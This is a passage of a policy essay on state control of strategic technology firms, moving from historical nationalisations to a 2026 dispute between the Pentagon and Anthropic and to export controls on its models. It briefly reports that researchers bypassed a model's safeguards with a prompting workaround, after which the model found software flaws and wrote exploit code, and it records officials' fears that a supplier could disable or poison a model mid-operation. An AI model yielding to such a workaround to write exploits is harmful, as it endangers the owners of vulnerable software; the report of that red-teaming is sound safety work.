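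The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won control of both houses. On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill. Wilson approved the return of the remaining stations to their owners, effective 1 March 1920, after almost three years of naval control. The navy kept the coastal stations it had bought. Congress let it carry private messages where commercial service was inadequate, at first for two years and from 1927 permanently.

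Most naval officers had meanwhile settled for a private company under American control. In 1919 Marconi was trying to buy 24 transmitters from the American company General Electric for just over $3 million. The transmitters used the Alexanderson alternator, then the best machine for sending signals across the Atlantic. Naval officers feared that the sale would let Marconi, a British company, dominate long-distance radio. Rear Admiral Bullard and a colleague met General Electric's directors on 7 and 8 April and asked them to call it off. The directors replied that they owed it to their shareholders to recover the development costs of more than $1 million, and that no American company could afford to buy the machines. They gave way after what Howeth describes as eloquent appeals to their patriotism.

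General Electric now had an expensive machine and no customer, so it set out to create a customer. It bought a controlling block of shares in American Marconi from the British parent company, which was reluctant to sell but agreed partly because it believed Congress might ban foreign control of stations on American soil. On 17 October 1919 General Electric incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi's business. Only American citizens could be directors or officers of RCA, and foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. The board invited President Wilson to nominate a naval officer to attend its meetings. Wilson approved Bullard, who attended 29 of the 32 meetings.

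The navy removed the foreign owner without the state buying any shares in RCA, but it gained little lasting control. General Electric and the navy had drafted a charter in which the navy promised to ask Congress to grant the company a monopoly, but Daniels hesitated, and General Electric went ahead without further government approval. Within about two and a half years, RCA's chairman, Owen Young, said he knew of no government department that could speak with authority on radio. The private company lasted until 1986, according to The College of New Jersey's *The Radio Corporation of America*.

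The navy may have overestimated the danger. The historian Hugh Aitken, whom Reason quotes, judged American fears of Marconi and British imperialism to be "at least exaggerated", partly because Britain's economy was in bad shape. But those fears were enough to make the American government act, and exaggerated fears about AI would probably be enough too.

### France nationalises its aircraft makers

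The clearest example of a state buying out a military industry in peacetime is from France. The Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties, won the 1936 election after promising to nationalise the arms makers. Veterans' associations regarded the owners as "merchants of death", and even some centre-right politicians supported nationalisation. In July the lower house passed the bill by 484 votes to 85, according to the Auckland Star's *State Control* (1936). The law also barred foreign companies from making war materials in France.

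According to *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman, 1990), the new air minister, Pierre Cot, was less concerned with profiteering than with inefficiency. France had too many small aircraft companies, which built slowly while Germany was rearming quickly, and earlier ministers had failed to persuade them to merge. Cot also hoped that state ownership would reduce unrest in the factories after a wave of strikes in June.

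The same law applied to the whole arms industry, but each ministry used it differently. The army took nine munitions firms and ran them as state factories. The navy took two minor firms and left the shipbuilders alone. The air ministry reorganised about 80 percent of the companies that built airframes (aircraft without their engines) into five regional companies. It owned two-thirds of the shares in each and left the rest to private investors. France needed warships as well as aircraft, so military importance can't explain the difference between the ministries. The condition of the aircraft industry and Cot's plans explain it better.

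Money also limited what Cot could nationalise. He wanted 400 million francs to buy out the owners but got 270 million, and Gnôme-et-Rhône, the dominant engine maker, was worth 231 million alone. Cot bought small stakes in it and its main rival, which gave the government seats on their boards, and nationalised a much weaker engine company outright. The state therefore took over most of the struggling part of the industry but still depended on the stronger part.

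The owners hardly resisted, partly because many of them did well out of it. Cot needed their engineers because his ministry didn't have the staff to run the industry. One official said that buying buildings and machines was only a question of money, but "to nationalize brains posed a more delicate problem". Cot solved it by putting the two most successful designers, Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch, in charge of two of the new companies on salaries of 300,000 francs a year. By one estimate, Potez received 65 million francs in compensation and Bloch 27.3 million. They also kept their research businesses, leased them to the state companies, and earned fees on the aircraft built from their designs. A government that took over an AI lab would face much the same problem with its researchers.

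Output fell at first, from 569 aircraft delivered to the air force in 1936 to 418 in 1937. The drop was less serious than it looks, because 226 of the 1937 aircraft were bombers, which take more time and material to build than fighters, and another study that Chapman cites puts the fall in output at 11 percent. But by the end of 1937 Germany was building six times as many aircraft as France.

Historians and other writers disagree about how much of this was due to nationalisation. According to MILAVIA, a website for aviation enthusiasts, nationalisation added to the chaos in factories already struggling with large orders. Chapman agrees that drawing up inventories and reorganising the plants disrupted production, but he thinks lack of money was a bigger obstacle. In 1937 the industry spent only 116 million francs on new plant and equipment. Gallais (2018), in *Tactical Effectiveness of the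 French Air Force*, also says Cot never got the funds he needed. Frankestein (1980), in *Intervention étatique et réarmement en France 1935-1939*, blames the private owners' earlier failures, which he thinks forced the state to become both manufacturer and banker.

Later events support the explanation based on money. Cot's successor, Guy La Chambre, got a much larger budget in 1938, and by September 1939 the ministry had handed out 2.3 billion francs for factories and machines. Deliveries rose from 41 warplanes in November 1938 to 176 in May 1939. State ownership probably helped too, because the president of the national companies could order them to specialise, whereas competing owners would have been much harder to convince. One plant made the wings of the Morane 406 fighter, another the fuselage and another the tail, while a fourth assembled the aircraft.

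Private ownership didn't prevent an increase either. Gnôme-et-Rhône doubled its monthly engine production between the end of 1938 and May 1940. The government requisitioned another private company, Amiot, because it was too slow, but one of the nationalised companies had trouble too. La Chambre later said that results depended on a firm's director rather than its owner. Britain expanded its aircraft production without nationalisation, partly by bringing in car makers. Nationalisation therefore seems to have reduced French output somewhat in 1937 and made the later expansion easier, but neither effect was as large as the budget's.

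Some of the testimony comes from people who had reputations to protect. In 1942 the Vichy regime tried former ministers at Riom for the defeat of 1940, and the air force and its factories were central to the arguments, according to *Victories in Defeat?*. La Chambre was one of the defendants, and Cot wrote his own defence afterwards.

State ownership did not prevent Germany from using French aircraft factories during the war. From July 1940 to August 1944, both state-owned and private companies worked for Germany, which took every aircraft and engine they made, according to *Working for the enemy*. All-Aero's *Aerocentre / Societe Nationale de Constructions Aeronautiques du Centre / SNCAC* (2023) reports that four of the nationalised groups continued under state control after the war.

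### Starlink and the war in Ukraine

The owners of Anglo-Persian, Marconi and the French aircraft companies were all willing to supply the state, but Elon Musk sometimes wasn't. His company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army came to rely on after Russia invaded in February 2022. Soldiers used it to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery.

In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive, Musk ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to a Reuters investigation in the Daily Asian Age, *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order said staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine still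 took Beryslav and Kherson later. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. The sources are anonymous, but people on both the company and Ukrainian sides described an outage.

The better-known dispute is over Crimea, where Walter Isaacson reported in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage because he feared that a planned attack on Russian ships might provoke a nuclear response. Musk denied this, saying that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Either way, a businessman decided whether another country's armed forces could use his network for an attack. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for some offensive purposes.

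This looks very much like the situation Thompson and Smith describe, but no government took over SpaceX. Ukraine had the strongest motive to do so but no power over an American company. The American government had that power, but Musk hadn't refused service to American forces, and some senior officials shared his fear that Russia would escalate.

The US government responded by buying more from SpaceX. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill. SpaceX also developed Starshield, a separate service for governments, and that September the US Space Force signed a contract for it worth up to $70 million. Musk wrote at the time that the government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it, while Starlink should remain a civilian network. If the arrangement works as he described,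 the state owns the system its forces depend on and SpaceX's shareholders still own the company. An AI lab could offer something similar by selling the Pentagon its own copy of a model.

By 2025 the American government had about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX. That year Musk quarrelled with President Trump and threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA uses to carry astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice that he was ending the contract. Trump also threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said that the government needed "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut it off. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump demanded something close to this from AI companies. Officials thought about better contracts even when dealing with a supplier that had no close rival and whose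 owner had openly threatened to withdraw a service.

### Chips, which no government seized

A list of only famous state interventions would make intervention look normal, so it should also include semiconductors, an essential technology that states mostly left with its owners. Missiles, radar and aircraft have needed semiconductors for decades, and Robert Noyce's refusal to design Intel's chips around military orders gave the Pentagon an early reason to worry about depending on a civilian industry. The American government still kept buying chips from private companies, and even its recent investment in Intel was only a minority stake.

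Governments have used other methods to protect their supply of chips. In 2018 the United States blocked a $117 billion takeover of the chip company Qualcomm. In 2014 China set up a fund with 138 billion yuan, about $22 billion, to build up its own chip industry. Hogarth gives both examples and lists nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade. Paying for research comes first and nationalising companies last. He expected governments to use the measures near the bottom of the list more often, perhaps starting with blocking or even reversing foreign takeovers.

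### What the cases have in common

| Case | War or peace | Suppliers | Had the owner refused the state? | Foreign ownership | How long state control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian, 1914 | Peace, just before a war | Several | No, the company wanted the investment | British, but Shell might have bought it | The state was a major shareholder until 1987 |
| American radio, 1917 | War | One dominant operator | No, though it opposed a state monopoly | British parent company | Almost three years, longer for the coastal stations |
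| French aircraft, 1936 | Peace, with Germany rearming | Many small firms | No, though the firms had resisted reform | None of importance | Past 1945 for four of the groups |
| Starlink, from 2022 | War for Ukraine, peace for the US | One, with no close rival | Yes, it refused Ukraine | Foreign to Ukraine, domestic for the US | The state never controlled the company |
| Chips | Both | Several | Rarely | States have blocked foreign buyers | No general takeover |

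In none of these cases did an owner's refusal lead to state ownership. When the state bought companies, the owners were mostly willing to sell, and when an owner did refuse an army, the result was a contract. This counts against the prediction that governments will seize an AI company because it sets conditions, but doesn't refute it, because none of these owners denied their own country's forces something they badly needed in a war. The American government did seize the steel mills in 1952, but that seizure arose from a labour dispute.

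Fear of foreign control was a stronger motive. It helped bring about Britain's investment in Anglo-Persian, the founding of RCA and the US intervention over Qualcomm, but only Britain bought a controlling stake. The leading American labs are already under American control, so this fear gives Washington little reason to nationalise them, though it is a good reason to stop foreigners from buying them.

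States also find it easier to buy companies that need money. Anglo-Persian was short of capital, and many of the French aircraft companies were inefficient and divided. The French government could not afford Gnôme-et-Rhône, the company it probably depended on most. By the same logic, a government is more likely to nationalise a bankrupt AI lab than a thriving one.

Party politics greatly influenced the outcome. Daniels thought a naval monopoly on radio was as necessary in 1919 as in 1917, but voters had elected a Congress that disagreed. In France, nationalisation became possible in 1936 because of votes won in an election in which anger at arms profits had played a large part, not because of the German threat. Military need gave ministers an argument for state ownership, but they still had to win over a legislature. The purchases also lasted longer than the seizure, as the navy kept the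 stations it had paid for but had to return those it had only commandeered.

Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. Adding nuclear weapons to the list would make state ownership look more likely, and adding trucks, computers and software would make it look less likely. The cases also differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. None of the companies looked capable of challenging a state, let alone defeating one. If Smith is right that an AI company could eventually do so, the history of oil and radio would be a poor guide to how a government would respond.

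Governments have also changed since the two world wars. Toh and Mullins describe how American planners in the Second World War allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages for industry. By the end of the 1970s the government was handing more and more technology development to private companies, and it gradually lost much of its ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials now depend more on their suppliers, which could make them more anxious to regain control, but the loss of ability also makes a takeover harder to carry out. The navy had been running the country's radio stations for more than a year and a half when Daniels asked Congress for a monopoly on radio, whereas the Pentagon has never run a frontier AI lab.

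## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power to compel

In the cases from oil to satellites, no owner denied its own country's armed forces something they badly needed. Anthropic came closer in February 2026, when it refused to drop two restrictions from its contract with the Pentagon. The government threatened to compel the company, then blacklisted it and bought from its competitors.

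### Two restrictions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

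Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon didn't object to the bans at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing wider use of Claude, on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this demand general policy. He signed a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in all of the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

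Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Dario Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. The surveillance objection was partly political, while the weapons objection was a manufacturer's judgement about what its product could safely do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

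One can accept the Pentagon's position without thinking that it planned either of the uses Anthropic had banned. A commander needs to know in advance whether a system will do what he asks, and Congress and the courts already decide what is lawful. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but to a military planner it sounds like having to ask a supplier for permission during a battle.

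The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, sided with the Pentagon. Writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but he objects to a supplier selling a mission-critical system and then reserving control over lawful uses of it.

### From the ultimatum to the blacklisting

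Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

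Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it", but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. He also threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help them do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. By then the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026).

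Congress wrote the supply-chain laws with foreign sabotage in mind. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier use of them on the public record, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They found no earlier case involving an American company.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had finished the day before. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Michael also faulted Anthropic for its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and for a question that one of its executives had apparently raised about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

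On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei a revised draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". It is hard to believe that he expected sabotage from a company he was about to sign with. He may have wanted to make an example of Anthropic and then buy from it, an explanation Judge Rita Lin later found plausible.

### The two court cases

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that have to be challenged in different courts. By the autumn the two courts had reached opposite conclusions.

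| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A Pentagon purchasing law, passed after a 2010 review of foreign threats | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Lin suspended the ban | 8 April: the appeals court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
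| Central finding | The government punished the company for criticising it | A supplier's restrictions can be a security risk whatever its motives |
| What followed | Judge Lin refused the government's request to delay her order | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found no basis for the fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, the company can't access it, change it or switch it off. It can replace the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Government lawyers eventually dropped the claim that the company had a back door and argued instead that it might "poison" a future model. Lin concluded that officials distrusted Anthropic mainly because it had argued with them in public, which made the ban retaliation for protected speech. She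 also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires. But she said the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

The Washington majority saw more danger in the restrictions themselves. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. He had said at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), that it hardly matters whether the worry concerns the current model or the next one, because everybody knows the Pentagon will need a very different model within three months. This is a good answer to the finding that Anthropic can't touch a model it has delivered, because a military customer depends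 on a stream of new models and the company decides how to train each of them.

The legal disagreement was over a few verbs in the 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk partly as someone's ability to "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave these words their plain dictionary meanings, which don't require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading makes a risk of any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that concern.

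Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court, and so far they have been half right. MeriTalk reported in April that, in practice, Anthropic couldn't take Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, and later rulings left it in roughly the same position. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to take the case because it had overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

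If the Washington ruling stands, future governments could shut out an American company because of its terms of sale, without having to prove that it meant any harm. The judges who refused to suspend the designation in April described the damage as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Blacklisting would give governments an alternative to seizure, but only when the armed forces can do without the supplier.

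### What the Defense Production Act allows

If the Pentagon couldn't do without Claude, it would have to make Anthropic supply the model, and the Defense Production Act is the obvious law to use. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, published the day after Hegseth's threat, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) set out what the government could demand under the Act. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but his analysis of the Act takes the government's arguments seriously.

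Agencies most often use the Act to place priority orders, which make a company fill a military order before anyone else's. If Anthropic's servers were overloaded, the Pentagon's requests would go to the front of the queue, but the Pentagon would still get the same product as everyone else. Agencies place such orders regularly, including for software.

The same section lets the president force a company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used allocation in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories, and again in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Otherwise presidents have hardly used the allocation power for seventy years, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein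 cites. So there is little precedent for how courts would treat an allocation order to an AI company.

A separate part of the Act lets the government demand information. The Biden administration relied on it for its 2023 reporting order, which makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. However, reporting to the government is a much smaller burden than having to build what it wants, and Republicans had objected even to the reporting.

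The Act also used to let the president requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the power to fix wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. This is a serious problem for Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate the labs under the Act. A president could perhaps use allocation to claim most of a lab's computing capacity for the armed forces, but the shareholders would still own the company.

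### Three demands the Pentagon could make

The government's case would be strongest if it asked only for faster access to a model that Anthropic already sells, a use of priority orders that Rozenshtein regards as well established. But such an order would have achieved nothing in February, because the Pentagon already had Claude and was objecting to the terms. It would be harder to compel a lab that withholds its newest model from sale. By default, the regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

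Hegseth seems to have wanted to demand the same model without the contractual limits. The outcome depends on whether Claude without those limits counts as the same product. The government could argue that it does, since the weights and abilities are identical and only the contract changes. Anthropic could reply that it offers no such service to anyone, so the government is asking for something new.

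The rules on priority orders help Anthropic somewhat, because a company may normally refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The government would therefore do better to rely on the allocation power, because its language about conditions is sweeping. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the wording slightly favours the government. Judge Lin's later findings probably help the government a little more, because she described the usage policy as purely contractual, which makes it hard to argue that the model would be a different product without it.

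Anthropic's best defence would be the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read vast new powers into vague laws. The Supreme Court had used it that same month to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It would be weaker here because Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry.

The Pentagon might also want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refuses certain tasks. The government's case is weakest here, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker argues that if Congress had wanted to make companies produce things they don't normally make, it should have said so clearly. Some federal agencies read the Act more broadly, and the government could also point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

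The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused, saying Congress had chosen not to give the FBI that authority. But the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act does grant a power to compel. Anthropic would also have a free speech argument. If deciding how to train a model is like an editor deciding what to publish, an order to remove the model's limits would force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether training decisions are comparable to editorial ones.

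So the Act is much more useful for getting what a lab already sells than for shaping what it builds next. This is a serious limitation if Katsas is right that the Pentagon will need a different model every few months.

The government might never need to test any of this in court. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so Bullock expects a company would comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order. Rozenshtein adds that the threat only has to be credible enough to change a company's behaviour. Anthropic resisted the threat, which may have been a bluff, but other labs may have given way earlier because they expected similar treatment.

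### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act, including the power to compel, has never been permanent. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, also from the Congressional Research Service, describes a bill that would extend the Act for five years and amend it.

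The administration kept using the Act after September. On 8 October it announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later Trump invoked the Act again for petroleum, EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported. Congress had therefore probably extended it in some form. The extension may have come in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, a stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September and that funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If so, the extension may also last only until then. It is unclear whether Congress adopted any of the changes in the five-year bill. The October announcements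 concerned spending rather than compulsion.

If the Defense Production Act expired, the government would lose some of its power to compel companies. During the lapse in late 2025, agencies couldn't place new contracts with priority ratings, although existing ones stayed in force, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An earlier lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, so even a lapse of a few weeks could remove the threat to use the Act in a similar dispute.

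The administration has been willing to use the Act on other industries. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that Trump turned to it in June to rebuild weapons stocks depleted by the war with Iran. The government wanted more weapons and oil, which suppliers were happy to produce. Anthropic was also happy to sell, but it set conditions, and the administration chose a different remedy for that problem.

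### Replacing Claude

Hegseth was right when he said he had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and other leading companies had accepted them for unclassified work.

It is less clear what OpenAI agreed to. The company said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and that it had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because the limits are tied to laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. If they are right, the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitor. If OpenAI's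 limits are as firm as it claimed, the Pentagon accepted the kind of limits it had punished Anthropic for insisting on, and the dispute was mostly about Anthropic's attitude.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Agencies could evidently replace one frontier model with another, at least for office work.

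The armed forces found it harder to stop using Anthropic's technology. American strikes on Iran used it hours after Trump announced the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Endrias and Rozenshtein cite. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. In October, Toh and Mullins were still describing trouble with mission-critical systems.

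Some of that delay may have legal causes. Judge Lin's March order restored the position before the ban while the case went on, and she gave this as the reason Anthropic still had federal contracts in August. The Washington designation stayed in force throughout, but officials who liked Claude had some reason to wait for the outcome. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome were advising contractors to consider dropping Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, so some contractors were still using them. The delay therefore isn't a reliable measure of how hard Claude is to replace.

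On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had written that the government didn't want Anthropic's technology, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the company's next model, Mythos. News reports said NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use it. The government gave Judge Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

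The punishment didn't make Anthropic give in either. The company told the court that the full ban would cost it between half and all of its revenue from military customers and contractors, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Yet its valuation rose during the case, and it sold shares to the public in November with both restrictions still in place.

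### Refusal without dependence

The dispute is strong evidence for people who doubt that states will take over AI companies. Anthropic refused the military's terms shortly before American strikes on Iran, under a president who called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and promised to use all his powers against it. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that can compel companies, but the administration never issued an order under it, and he did not threaten to take ownership of Anthropic.

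Supporters of the takeover forecast can reply that the armed forces didn't need Claude badly enough for the dispute to test the forecast. The government lost some convenience, and perhaps some quality, but it kept its ability to fight. Mythos was more likely to be irreplaceable, at least for a few weeks. But Anthropic offered it to the government, free to national security customers for some of the work, so the government had no need to seize it.

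The supporters are right about this, but then they can't also use the dispute as evidence for their forecast. Endrias and Rozenshtein saw it as the beginning of a "partial nationalization", in which the state takes the technology or, failing that, destroys the company so that nobody else dares to negotiate. That fairly described the threats in the last week of February. It fits the following months poorly, because the Pentagon kept negotiating, judges blocked much of the punishment, and other agencies sought the company's next product.

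The dispute is strong evidence against the cruder prediction that a government will seize any AI company that tries to set limits on military use. Anthropic set limits publicly and refused to loosen them, and its shareholders still own the company.

For a proper test, the only lab with a model for some vital task would have to refuse the government. If the armed forces also needed that lab's next model, the Defense Production Act would be a doubtful basis for ordering the lab to supply it. Officials would then have to bargain, ask Congress for a stronger power to compel, or try to take the company over. During a war, they might not be willing to wait for Congress.

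## Export controls, release reviews and state shareholdings

In February 2026 the administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but never issued the order. In June it used export law to take the company's two newest models off the market in a single evening, with a letter from the Commerce Department. Export law was a much faster way to control a lab than the Defense Production Act, and it didn't require the government to own anything. That year the administration also set up government testing of new models and discussed taking shares in the companies that make them.

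### How a rule about foreigners shut off a model for Americans

American export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A chip maker can comply by checking its engineers' passports, but a company that offers a model over the internet would have to know the nationality of every user.

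On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software. On 12 June, a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

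Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the ban on foreign staff might have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

The worry came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

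The administration considered the problem much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two. It also fits better with the government reportedly having no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the whole problem. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw.

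### The legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions behind the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce notify a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can send these notices without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments, and had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

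Neither provision fits the case well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown also considers it novel to treat a model as controlled technology, and to treat using one remotely as an export. Commerce said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

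Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that letting foreign labs question a stronger model may be nearly as bad as handing it over, because they can train their own models on its answers (distillation). The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports cover only the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model count as one.

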